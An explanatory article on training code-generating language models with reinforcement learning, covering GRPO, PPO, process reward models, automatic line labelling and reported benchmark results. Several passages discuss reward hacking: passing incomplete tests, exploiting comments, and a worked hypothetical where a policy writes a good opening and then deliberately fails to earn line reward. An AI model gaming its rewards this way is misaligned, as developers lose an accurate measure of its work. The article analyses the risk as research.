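# Dense, verifiable line-level rewards for training code-generating models

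## How code models are trained on rewards, and what a dense, checkable reward is

Developers train code-writing language models in stages. In the early stages, the model learns to imitate a very large body of existing code and prose by predicting the next piece of text. A later stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own programs, software scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is a single number for the whole program, 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any.

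A single pass/fail score is easy to compute but carries little information. A program with one wrong character gets the same 0 as a program that does not run. Researchers have therefore looked for finer scores that a machine can still check, such as credit for each test passed, penalties for lines that an execution trace links to a failure, or a score for each line of code. The ideal is a dense, verifiable, line-level reward, which gives every line a score that can be checked automatically, but most methods achieve only part of this.

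### Sampling a program and testing it

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws the token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and one complete answer is called a *rollout*. Rollouts for the same problem usually differ because the draws are random, and training depends on those differences.

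Take a prompt that asks for a Python function to count the positive numbers in a list. One rollout might be:

```
1  def count_pos(xs):
2      n = 0
3      for x in xs:
4          if x >= 0:
5              n += 1
6      return n
```

The comparison in line 4 should be `>`, because zero is not a positive number. The function overcounts when the list contains a zero and is correct on every other list. Suppose the problem comes with four tests. The function correctly returns 2, 0 and 0 for `[3, -1, 2]`, `[-4, -7]` and `[]`, but for `[0, 5]` it returns 2 where the test expects 1.

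The *outcome reward* turns these four results into one number. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, which is 1 if the program passes all unit tests and 0 otherwise. `count_pos` fails the fourth test, so it earns 0. Without that test, it would have earned 1 despite its bug. The reward measures agreement with the tests, which comes close to correctness only when the tests are thorough. Incomplete tests allow *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

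### From a reward to a change in the model

Training uses the *advantage*, which is the rollout's reward minus the expected reward for that problem, rather than the raw reward. The update changes the model's weights so that each token of the rollout becomes more probable in its context if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. A larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change.

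The expected reward has to come from somewhere. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, it comes from the rollouts themselves. Software samples a group of rollouts for one problem, scores each of them and subtracts the group's mean:

advantage of a rollout = its reward − mean reward of the group

If one of four rollouts passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the passing program an advantage of +0.75 and each failing program −0.25. Every token in a program receives that program's advantage. The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 here, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) omits this division because it introduces a bias that depends on the problem's difficulty. With the division,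 a lone success among eight rollouts gets +2.65, while each of four successes among eight gets +1.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* introduced in 2017. Both algorithms limit how far one round of training can move the policy. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. The main difference is how they estimate the expected reward. PPO uses a second network, the *value model*, which predicts the rollout's final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far.

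A value model can, in principle, assign blame to a specific part of a program, which a group mean cannot. Suppose it predicts 0.6 after line 3 of `count_pos` and 0.1 once `>=` has appeared. Because the prediction drops by 0.5 at the comparison, most of the penalty goes there, even though the only reward arrives at the end of the program. In practice, such a value model is hard to get. *DeepSeekMath* drops it because it is typically about as large as the policy, which adds substantial memory and compute, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it difficult to train predictions that are accurate at every token.

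PPO for language models usually also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At each token, the training software compares the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give that token, and subtracts a small amount from the reward as the two diverge. This practice comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the rewards. A policy that drifts far from the starting model can begin to produce text that the reward model overrates, and the penalty discourages this drift. There is less reason for the penalty when tests replace the reward model, and usage varies. The GRPO objective in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) combines a 1-or-0 reward with a drift penalty, whereas *Implicit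 Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also uses a rule-based check but omits the penalty.

### What a single score loses

Suppose all four rollouts fail. Their rewards are all 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The test results then don't change any token's probability, and if the objective has a drift penalty, only that penalty affects the update. This is true even if one of the programs was `count_pos`, one character from correct, and the other three crashed on their first line. The advantages are also all 0 when every rollout passes, because each reward equals the mean.

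This is normal on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power). Even a group of 64, the size used in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, contains none 53% of the time. Larger groups are still a common remedy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a rollout's advantage is measured entirely against the other rollouts in its group. Another option is to discard the groups without a success. The training procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores only samples with a nonzero advantage and updates the model once it has collected enough of them. This keeps samples with no learning signal out of the update, but the computing time used to generate them is wasted.

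PPO does slightly better here, at least for a while. If the value model predicted a reward of 0.1, each failure has an overall advantage of about −0.1, so the update still changes the policy. But it only makes the policy's current attempts less likely, with no indication of what to write instead, and the effect fades as the value model's prediction approaches 0.

A different problem arises when some rollouts pass and others fail because of a local error. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, let `count_pos` be one of the failures. Its advantage of −0.25 applies equally to `n = 0`, the loop, `return n` and the incorrect `>=`. If the function is 30 tokens long, the update pushes down the probability of all 30, even though only one is wrong. Working out which parts of a program caused its success or failure is called *credit assignment*, and a uniform advantage does not do this within a program.

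How much damage this does depends on the rest of the group. Imagine that the passing rollout is the same function with `>` in line 4, and that all three failures are copies of the version with `>=`. The tokens before the comparison then receive one push of +0.75 and three of −0.25, which sum to zero. At the comparison, `>` receives +0.75 and `>=` receives −0.75 in total. The group has located the bug with no line-level information at all. (Lines 5 and 6 fare less well. Their probabilities depend on the text before them, so a push on `n += 1` after `>` does not cancel a push on `n += 1` after `>=`.)

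Real rollouts are rarely this similar. One program may use a loop, another a list comprehension, and a third may sort the list first, so the correct lines of a failing program may have no counterpart in the successful ones to offset the penalty. These errors average out over enough samples because the expected update is in the right direction. Coarse credit therefore mostly adds noise, which means that training needs more rollouts. To improve on it, a finer reward has to remove more noise than it adds in error.

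### Early attempts at finer feedback

Researchers have criticized uniform credit since the first work on reinforcement learning for general-purpose code. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) pointed out that one extra space can make a Python program fail with an indentation error, and that giving every token the same reward then heavily penalizes the correct parts. Their system gives each program one of four grades: −1 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, and +1 if it passes every test. `count_pos` would get −0.3. The system then subtracts the grade of a baseline program, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable token. A program that runs but fails a test therefore still gets a positive reward if the baseline crashed.

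They then weight each token using a second network, the critic, which they train to predict which of the four outcomes a whole program will have. A token's weight is the probability the critic assigns, at that token, to the program's true outcome. Nobody labels individual tokens. Because the weight lies between 0 and 1, it can shrink the penalty on a correct line in a failing program but cannot turn it into a reward.

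Le and colleagues tested this on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, half of them for training. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single program from the model passes all tests of a problem. A model with 770 million parameters scored 1.62% when every token received the same reward and 2.20% when the critic weighted the rewards. A fixed rule that lowers the weight from the first token to the last reached 1.64%, so the critic's weights apparently reflected more than token position. The same model had scored 2.00% before this stage of training, so uniform rewards made it worse and the critic's weights raised its score by only 0.2 percentage points. The experiment supports assigning credit more finely, but it used a small model that failed nearly every problem.

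A year later, the system PPOCoder brought PPO to pre-trained code models. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the four grades and added two measures of resemblance to a reference solution. One is the share of the reference's syntax-tree fragments that also occur in the generated program; the other compares how data flows between variables in the two programs. The model receives both measures with the test result at the token that ends the program, and only the drift penalty applies at every token. The reward can take many more values than before, but it is still given at a single token, and the value model has to spread it back over the earlier ones.

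Le and colleagues had already decided against scoring code by its similarity to a reference solution, because such scores correlate poorly with whether a program works. For example, the incorrect `count_pos` would score well because it differs from a correct solution by only one operator, while a correct one-line solution using Python's `sum` would look quite unlike a reference with a loop.

The idea of judging each step separately came from mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in a model's written solution to a school-level problem. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and all steps from there on counted as incorrect. They used these labels to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which is a reward model that scores partial answers. A partial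 answer in mathematics is the solution up to the end of a given step, and in code it is usually the program up to the end of a given line.

Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps hardly changed how often the final answer was right, but it did reduce errors in the reasoning. Without reward models, training on final answers gave a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, and imitating human-written solutions, which they count as process-based, gave 22.3%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when a model with no training on worked solutions learned from final answers alone, compared with 3.8% when a model learned from the PRM. Training against a learned reward model whose labels came only from final answers lowered the 12.4% to 5.5%, because the reward model's predictions for single steps agreed better with the human marks than with its own training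 labels. The critic in CodeRL relies on much the same effect, since it learns from whole programs and then scores their parts.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) expanded the experiment to 800,000 human step labels on harder competition problems. The PRM selected one of many sampled solutions to each problem, and the solution it selected was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On a set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to select solutions and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them on its scores, so their results don't show what happens when a policy is trained to raise those scores.

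They also saw no simple way to automate the step labels. Later researchers found several, and *LeanPRM* (2026) lists estimates from sampled continuations, tree search, and checks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Sampled continuations suit code because tests can judge them, and Dai and colleagues used them to train a PRM that scores each line of a program. The math researchers had wanted to catch correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Dai and colleagues had less need for this because a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests, so they wanted the PRM mainly for rollouts that fail.

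### Three questions about a reward

All of these methods have been called "dense", and several "verifiable", but they have little in common beyond being meant to improve on a single reward of 1 or 0. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, sorts rewards by source, granularity and how designers combine them. For line-level rewards, it helps to split granularity in two, which gives three questions.

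A verifiable reward comes from a fixed automatic check. Kyars's online reference book *What is RLVR?* lists checkable task outcomes, execution feedback and formal validation among the sources. In RLHF, by contrast, a learned model predicts the score. Process reward models (PRMs) also predict scores, even when they are trained on test results. Dai and colleagues trained their PRM on labels produced by tests, but during reinforcement learning it predicts each line's score without a test to confirm it, so the score can be wrong in ways a test result cannot. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, makes the same distinction, describing PRMs as reward models applied to individual steps that remain open to gaming.

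Rewards differ in how many distinct values the score can take. The outcome reward has two and CodeRL's grades have four. The *pass-rate reward*, the fraction of tests that a program passes, has five when there are four tests, and gives `count_pos` 0.75. With more values, programs in a group tie less often, so there are fewer groups in which every program has zero advantage. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for the pass rate, but also found that a model trained on it could end up worse than one trained on the outcome reward.

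The number of values a score can take does not determine which tokens it applies to. A pass rate of 0.75 is finer than a pass/fail score of 0, but GRPO still spreads the resulting advantage evenly over all six lines. A PRM for code gives a score at the end of every line, but that score can also affect earlier lines. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes for step scores, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. A bad score for line 4 therefore also lowers the advantage of tokens in lines 1 to 3, because earlier choices may have led to the later mistake, but it does not affect lines 5 and 6.

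| Family | What produces the score | Distinct values | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Tests | Two | Whole program |
| Graded outcome with critic (Le and colleagues) | Tests; a learned critic sets the weights | Four grades, continuous weights | Every token, with different weights |
| Tests plus reference match (Shojaee and colleagues) | Tests and a fixed comparison with a reference solution | Many | Last token |
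| Pass-rate reward | Tests | Number of tests plus one | Whole program |
| Line-level PRM (Dai and colleagues) | Learned model, with training labels from tests | Continuous | End of each line |
| Blame from execution traces | Tests, plus a rule or model that interprets the trace | Depends on the method | Suspect lines |
| Analysers and formal verifiers | Fixed analysis or proof check | Two or more | Usually the whole program |
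| Reward model in RLHF | Learned model, with training labels from human preferences | Continuous | Whole answer |

Fixed checks mostly score whole programs, and scores for single lines come mostly from learned models, because a line of ordinary Python doesn't declare what it must produce. Bhat can check individual steps automatically because his system assembles solutions from ten building blocks, each with declared input and output types and a condition that its output must meet. In an ordinary Python function, the line `if x >= 0:` is valid syntax, compares numbers with a number and runs without error, and it would be correct if the function were meant to count non-negative numbers. Only a test that runs the finished function on a list with a zero exposes the mistake, and the result of that test applies to all six lines together.

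## How lines of code are labelled automatically

A line-level PRM learns from examples, and each example needs a label that marks the program as good or bad up to a given line. Human annotators supplied such labels for mathematics, but the best PRM that Dai and colleagues trained for code learned from about six million lines. Automatic methods get the labels from tests. Tests can only judge a finished program, so the labelling software has to turn a partial program into a complete one. It can have a model write the missing lines, or it can start from a correct program and change one line. (A crash's stack trace or a security analyser can also flag a line, but only for the kinds of fault that they detect.)

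### Completing the program from a given line

Dai and colleagues start with a program that the policy has written. Their software cuts the program after some line, and the policy writes up to K = 20 new endings for the part before the cut, called the prefix. The software then runs each resulting program on the problem's tests. The prefix gets the label +1 if any of these programs passes every test, and −1 if none does. Comment lines get 0, because a policy could otherwise earn reward by writing comments, which are easier to write than correct code.

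The programs in their data average about 17 lines, so testing every prefix could take 17 × 20 = 340 completions per program. Binary search reduces this. It assumes that each program has a single turning point, with recoverable prefixes before it and unrecoverable ones after it. For a program of T lines, the procedure is:

```
low = 1;  high = T;  first_bad = T + 1
while low <= high:
    m = (low + high) // 2        # middle line, rounded down
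    if any of K completions of lines 1..m passes all tests:
        low = m + 1              # turning point is later
    else:
        first_bad = m            # turning point is here or earlier
        high = m - 1
lines before first_bad get +1, the rest get -1
```

Each pass through the loop halves the range, so a 17-line program needs at most five prefixes and 100 completions. For one of their two policies, Dai and colleagues sampled five programs for each of roughly 30,000 problems at four points during an earlier training run. That is about 600,000 programs and potentially tens of millions of completions. The actual number of completions is lower because sampling stops at the first success, but they still list the computation required among the method's limitations.

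The assumption of a single turning point holds for a perfect programmer. If the first eight lines can lead to a correct program, so can the first three, since lines 4 to 8 are one possible way to continue. But the assumption can fail for a real model with 20 attempts. Suppose line 6 contains the key idea for a hard problem. The model may never find that idea from the first three lines, yet finish easily when given the first six. If the binary search tests line 3 and all 20 attempts fail, it skips the later lines and labels them all −1.

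### What a prefix label means

The six-line function from earlier, `count_pos`, has `>=` in line 4 where `>` should be. The search begins at line 3. The policy can easily continue from there with the correct comparison, so lines 1 to 3 get +1. The search then tests the first five lines, and the result depends on the model that completes them.

A model that never repairs the error will write `return n` or something equivalent, and all 20 programs will fail on the list with a zero. The search moves back to line 4, which fails as well, and lines 4 to 6 all get −1. An ideal model would notice the problem and add `if x == 0: n -= 1` after line 5, inside the loop. This is clumsy but correct, so line 5 gets +1, and so does line 4. Only line 6 gets −1, because `return n` ends the function before anything can undo the overcount. The labels now approve the faulty comparison and condemn a line with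 nothing wrong in it. (Even line 6 is recoverable if the ending may define `count_pos` a second time, since Python uses the later definition.)

A line labelled +1 may still be wrong, because the label means only that this model can still recover from that point. The label also applies to the whole prefix, so if line 4 is the first bad line, a later line such as `n += 1` gets −1 because of what precedes it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for recording only the first wrong step, which is that the correctness of later steps can become ambiguous.

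The label also depends on chance. If each completion repairs the error with probability p, at least one of 20 does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^20, which is 18% when p is 1%, 64% when p is 5% and 88% when p is 10%. Between these values, the same line can get different labels on different runs. The formula also applies to prefixes without errors. If the policy solves a hard problem from a correct opening 1% of the time, the opening gets −1 in 82% of cases.

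Dai and colleagues print one labelled program in full, written to find the shortest string that does not occur in any of a list of dangerous passwords. The search finds no error in the lines that read the input or in a helper function that checks whether one string contains another. It places the turning point at the next line, `def generate_strong_password():`, because none of the 20 endings supplied a correct body for that function. The header itself is not a mistake, since a correct body could follow it. The real error comes two lines later, where the program passes the helper its arguments in the wrong order.

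The trained PRM did better than the labels on this program, which was not in its training data. It scored the header +0.87 and the next line +0.93, and its first negative score, −0.69, fell on the faulty call. A PRM can average out some of the noise in the labels because its training minimizes the squared difference between its score and the label. If similar prefixes get +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, the best single prediction is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Averaging helps with errors that vary from one program to the next, but not with systematic errors, such as those caused by a model that reliably patches a certain kind of bug.

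### Changing one line of a correct solution

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRLCoder, which labels lines without sampling endings. It starts from a reference solution known to be correct, so every prefix of that solution counts as positive. A second language model, the teacher, then rewrites one line at a time, either mutating it to change what it does or refactoring it to do the same thing in another way. The software puts the new line into the original solution and runs the tests. If the program passes them all, the new line is labelled positive; otherwise, it is labelled negative. The training example contains only the code up to the new line.

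For a correct version of `count_pos`, the teacher might refactor line 4 to `if 0 < x:`, which passes, or mutate it to `if x >= 0:`, which fails on the list with a zero. Every other line is known to be correct, so a failure points to the altered line, regardless of what a sampling model could have repaired.

| Line of the faulty `count_pos` | Prefix label if the model never repairs the error | Prefix label from an ideal model | Mutation label |
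|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1 | +1 | Positive |
| 4, `if x >= 0:` | −1 | +1 | Negative |
| 5, `n += 1` | −1 | +1 | None |
| 6, `return n` | −1 | −1 | None |

Mutation labels have their own bias, because they depend on whether a line works with the rest of one particular solution. Suppose the teacher changes line 2 from `n = 0` to `total = 0`. The program now crashes at `n += 1`, so the new line is labelled negative, although it is a good way to start the function. Prefix completion would label it positive, because the model could go on to use `total`. A policy that writes a different solution may therefore get little useful guidance from mutation labels. The examples also stop at the altered line, so the PRM gets no training on the code that follows a mistake, which can make up most of a failing rollout.

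The labels also depend heavily on the tests. Ye and colleagues took their solutions from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems with three tests each, and found that some lines with errors still passed. They had a language model write more tests to try to cover every path through the code. That helps, but a test can run a line without exposing a mistake in it. Running `count_pos` on `[3, -1, 2]` executes every line and takes both branches at line 4, yet it gives the same answer for `>` and `>=`. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, make this point about test suites in general and recommend measuring what share of deliberately inserted bugs the tests catch. PRLCoder also alters lines to insert bugs, but it uses the tests to decide which altered lines are wrong, so bad lines that a weak suite misses become positive examples.

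The resulting training set is small, with 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative examples. On held-out examples, the trained scorer was right 76% of the time, against 56% for always answering "positive". It correctly labelled 84% of the positive lines but only 65% of the negative ones, so it accepted about one bad line in three. These figures measure agreement with labels made in the same way, on errors that the teacher introduced. Ye and colleagues report that the errors in their data overlap substantially with those of the policy they wanted to train. Prefix completion needs this check less because it labels the policy's own programs. Mutation takes much less compute than prefix completion, since each label requires one rewrite and one run of the tests, but it needs a reference solution for every problem.

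### Measuring the noise against human labels

Researchers can check automatic labels in mathematics, where people have already marked the steps of many solutions. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) took some of the steps for which Lightman and colleagues had collected human labels and relabelled them with Dai and colleagues' rule, which counts a step as good if any completion succeeds. Seven models wrote the completions, and the automatic labels agreed with the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps.

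Using a larger model did not solve the problem. Among three general-purpose models from the same family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both reached 61%, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%. A stronger model is less likely to fail after a good step, but it is also more likely to notice and correct a bad step, which makes the bad step look good. The `n -= 1` patch in `count_pos` is an example of such a correction in code.

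To handle the corrections, Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful completion and decide whether it succeeded by revising or rejecting the step in question. If so, the success no longer counts. Under this rule, the patched `count_pos` would not count as a success for line 4, which would again be labelled the first bad line. Agreement with the human labels rose for every model, in one case from 61% to 71%. Even in that case, more than a quarter of the labels still differ from the human ones, and the labels now depend on a learned judge as well as a fixed check.

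They then train a PRM on the filtered labels, replace any label that differs from its prediction by more than a set amount, and repeat. They tested the resulting PRM on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a mathematical solution. Its score balances finding errors against recognizing solutions that have none. The score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 with both steps. The second step works only if the PRM is right more often than the labels it replaces. The password program shows that this can happen in code, but one program is little evidence of how often it does.

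Whether all of this disagreement is noise depends on the purpose of the PRM. Xie and colleagues hold that a step is correct or incorrect regardless of who continues from it, so a label that changes with the model must be partly wrong. That is the right standard for a PRM meant to find bugs. Reinforcement learning also needs an estimate of how likely the current policy is to succeed from a given point, which should change with the policy. Dai and colleagues call their labels a "hard" estimate of this value. The estimate is crude because a prefix that succeeds 20% of the time gets +1 almost as often as one that succeeds 95% of the time. The share of completions that pass would be a closer estimate, but it requires running all K of them.

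### Larger steps and graded labels

Much of the later work on code still labels parts of an answer, but not single lines. Ye and colleagues moved in this direction in the conference version of their paper, published in November 2025. They used harder problems and a stronger teacher, and labelled either lines or blocks of several statements. The line-level scorer was right about 75% of the time, much as before. They also trained policies on pairs of good and bad segments with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The policy trained on blocks solved 38.8% of the test problems, and the one trained on lines solved 36.7%. Ye and colleagues suggest that many lines are too unimportant to teach a scorer anything, and that long prefixes make it hard to judge lines near the end of a program.

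*DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) treats each whole function as one step. Its prompt asks the model to write a main function first and helper functions after it, and the PRM scores the program at the end of each function. This reduces the number of steps, which can reach the hundreds when every line of a long program is labelled. It also loses detail, since `count_pos` would be a single step labelled with its test result. The paper keeps prefix completion but uses the share of completions that pass as the label. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the completions, so the labels reflect what that model could recover from, but the PRM later scored programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

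The method reduces noise in the labels on partial programs by using the test results of finished programs, which are far more reliable. The training software updates the PRM once on the current labels, checks how well the updated PRM predicts those test results, and shifts each label in whichever direction would have reduced the PRM's error. It never checks directly whether the label on a given function is right.

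Correcting the labels had a small measured benefit. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, had o4-mini write eight programs for each of 131 recent contest problems and used the PRM to pick one. The PRM picked a correct program for 80.9% of the problems with label correction and 80.2% without it, a difference of one problem. A reward model that scored only whole programs reached 79.4%, two problems fewer than the full method. On a larger set of 454 problems, the full method beat the whole-program model by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points with each of the four other policies tested. This result is better evidence for scoring individual functions than for correcting labels.

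*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) labels the steps of a plan instead of lines of code. A model writes the plan in ordinary language, one thought at a time, before it writes any code. A tree search tries several next thoughts at each point and turns the resulting plans into programs. Each thought's label is the average share of tests passed by all the programs that descend from it. For example, if the thought "count the elements that are not negative" led to several versions of `count_pos` that each passed three of four tests, its label would be 0.75. If the label counted only programs that passed every test, it would be 0, the same as for a thought whose programs passed none. In the paper's experiments, graded labels led to programs that passed more tests on average, but the share of problems solved completely was about the same.

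CodePRM also receives the finished program and the results of running it on public tests, including error messages. Li and colleagues report that a PRM built in the usual way, without this information, chose among candidate programs no better than random scores did. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the information, because the usual PRM also differed in learning from 0-or-1 labels. But general-purpose models without special training also judged thoughts better when they saw the test results, so the results help. Access to the results also explains some of CodePRM's large lead over other published PRMs, which judged the same thoughts without them.

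Zhang and colleagues object that CodePRM is not really a process reward model (PRM), since it needs a finished program to run and so cannot score a partial one. That matters less for its intended use, finding the weak thought in a failed attempt and having the model rewrite it. *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) questions whether code needs a trained PRM at all. Its method runs finished programs and has an existing language model use the results to judge the reasoning behind them. In its experiments, these judgments worked better than line-level scoring, which meant judging incomplete reasoning. Both studies use already trained models to find better programs, so they leave open whether line-level scores help during training, when imperfect scores for each line may still be better than a single 0 for the whole program.

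### Choosing which programs to learn from

Training the PRM on fewer programs removes some of the noise. Dai and colleagues sorted the policy's programs into those that pass at once, those that fail but have a recoverable prefix, and those for which the search finds no recoverable prefix. They trained PRMs on four selections of this data and used each PRM to train a policy. The last column gives the policy's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

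| Programs used to train the PRM | Number | Lines labelled −1 | Policy's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 838,000 | 44% | 26.9% |
| All except those for problems where no program had a recoverable prefix | 630,000 | 24% | 27.8% |
| Only those for problems with a mixture of kinds | 485,000 | 28% | 26.9% |
| Only those that fail but have a recoverable prefix | 352,000 | 13% | 29.8% |

The same policy scored 28.2% when it trained on test results without a PRM. PRMs from three of the four selections slightly lowered that score, and only the PRM from the smallest selection raised it. The differences are modest and the table gives one score for each selection, so the order of the other three may not mean much.

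A plausible reason for the result is that a PRM can fit many of the −1 labels by recognizing hard problems and giving every line a low score. Problems with no recoverable prefix account for a quarter of the programs but more than 60% of the −1 labels, judging by the table and the average program lengths. On such a problem, even a line that correctly reads the input gets −1, so the label reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the line. Programs that pass at once have the opposite fault, since all their lines except comments get +1. A program that fails but has a recoverable prefix contains both labels for the same problem, so the PRM has to use the code to tell them apart.

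In that last group, programs average 17 lines, of which only about two get −1. Either the policy makes most of its mistakes near the end, or it often recovers from earlier ones, as the ideal model did with `count_pos`. Both cases produce the same labels, and in the second the PRM learns to reward the lines that contain the mistakes.

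## Rewarding each line during training

A trained PRM can supply a reward at the end of each line and give PPO's value model a better starting point. Dai and colleagues tested these uses separately and together. The line rewards are riskier because the code model learns to write more of the lines that the PRM scores too highly, including faulty lines that its training labels mark as correct.

### Adding line scores to the test result

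To the usual test result at the last token, Dai and colleagues add a reward at each token that ends a line. The PRM reads the problem and the program up to that point and returns a score, normally between −1 and 1. For a program of T lines, the total is:

total reward = test result + λ × (sum of line scores ÷ T) − drift penalty

The test result is 1 or 0. The weight λ is 0.25 if the program fails and 0.025 if it passes. Dai and colleagues chose these values so that the PRM guides the policy mainly when the policy can't learn from the tests, and has little influence once a correct program exists.

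Dividing by T turns the sum into an average, which also lies between −1 and 1. Leaving the drift penalty aside, a failing program can therefore earn at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975. Even a failing program with the highest possible PRM score would earn 0.725 less than a passing program with the lowest.

Suppose the PRM gives the first three lines of the faulty `count_pos` a score of +1 and the other three −1. Each line's reward is its score times 0.25/6, which is about +0.042 for the first three lines and −0.042 for the others. The update for a token depends on all the rewards from its line onwards, minus the value model's prediction.

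| Line | Score | Reward at end of line | Rewards from this line onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, `def count_pos(xs):` | +1 | +0.042 | 0 |
| 2, `n = 0` | +1 | +0.042 | −0.042 |
| 3, `for x in xs:` | +1 | +0.042 | −0.083 |
| 4, `if x >= 0:` | −1 | −0.042 | −0.125 |
| 5, `n += 1` | −1 | −0.042 | −0.083 |
| 6, `return n` | −1 | −0.042 | −0.042 |

The faulty comparison has the lowest total. Its own score is no worse than those of lines 5 and 6, but their scores also lower its total. The line rewards for the whole program add up to 0, while a program that is beyond repair from its first line gets −0.25. The outcome reward would be 0 for both, but with line rewards the update favours `count_pos`.

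The gap between 0.25 and 0.975 ranks passing programs above failing ones, but it doesn't guarantee that trying to pass yields the highest expected reward. Suppose that a genuine attempt at a hard problem passes 10% of the time with perfect line scores, and that failed attempts average a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.1 × 1.025, or about 0.10. A 20-line program with 19 sound lines and a last line that always makes it fail receives 0.25 × 18/20 = 0.225. Unless its chance of passing exceeded about 22%, the policy would get more reward by writing a good opening and never solving the problem. Dai and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

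Finding the ends of lines takes some care because, in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-7B, one of their two policies, a line break often shares a token with the characters before it, such as a closing bracket and a colon. They gave line rewards only at the 50 most frequent tokens that contain a line break, so a line that ends in a rarer token gets no score. *BoostAPR* (2026), which uses PPO for program repair, scores edited spans of code instead. One reward model scores the whole output, and another scores each edited span from the average of its internal representations of the span's tokens.

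### Starting the value model from the PRM

Dai and colleagues could initialize PPO's value model with the PRM's weights because the two models make similar kinds of predictions. They had initialized the PRM from the value model of an earlier run that used only test results, then refined it with the line labels.

The predictions don't match exactly, because the PRM's scores run from −1 to 1 while a test result is 0 or 1, and the PRM's labels only roughly measure the chance of passing. But the value model keeps learning from actual rewards during PPO, which gradually corrects these differences.

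This makes value initialization safer than line rewards. If the initial value model overrates a kind of code, the policy gets no extra reward for writing it, because the reward still comes from the tests. The error distorts the advantages until training corrects the value model. With line rewards, the PRM stays fixed, so the policy keeps getting extra reward for lines the PRM overrates.

### Measured gains

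Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size. The table gives pass@1 on 612 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 23.5% |
| None, test results only | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Value model only | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Line rewards only | 28.5% | 28.9% |
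| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

Using the PRM both ways raised the score by 2.6 percentage points (about 16 problems) for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points (about 10 problems) for Doubao-Lite. For Qwen2.5-7B, this doubled the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the value model, which on its own did not raise Doubao-Lite's score on this benchmark. Each score averages ten programs per problem, which reduces sampling noise, but each configuration has only one score, so the smaller differences could come from chance variation between training runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.0% with line rewards alone and 74.3% with both uses.

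The two models also improved on different problems. Qwen2.5-7B gained most on easy problems, where pass@1 rose from 60.9% to 66.3%. Doubao-Lite gained only on medium problems, from 7.2% to 12.0%. Training on test results alone had lowered its score there from 9.3% to 7.2%. Scores on hard problems barely changed, from 1.4% to 1.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.7% to 1.6% for Doubao-Lite. This is disappointing because the argument for dense rewards is largely that they should help on problems where nearly every program fails.

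The PRM may have broadened the policy's search. Given 30 attempts at each training problem, the Doubao-Lite policy trained with both uses of the PRM solved nearly 4% more of the problems than the one trained on tests alone.

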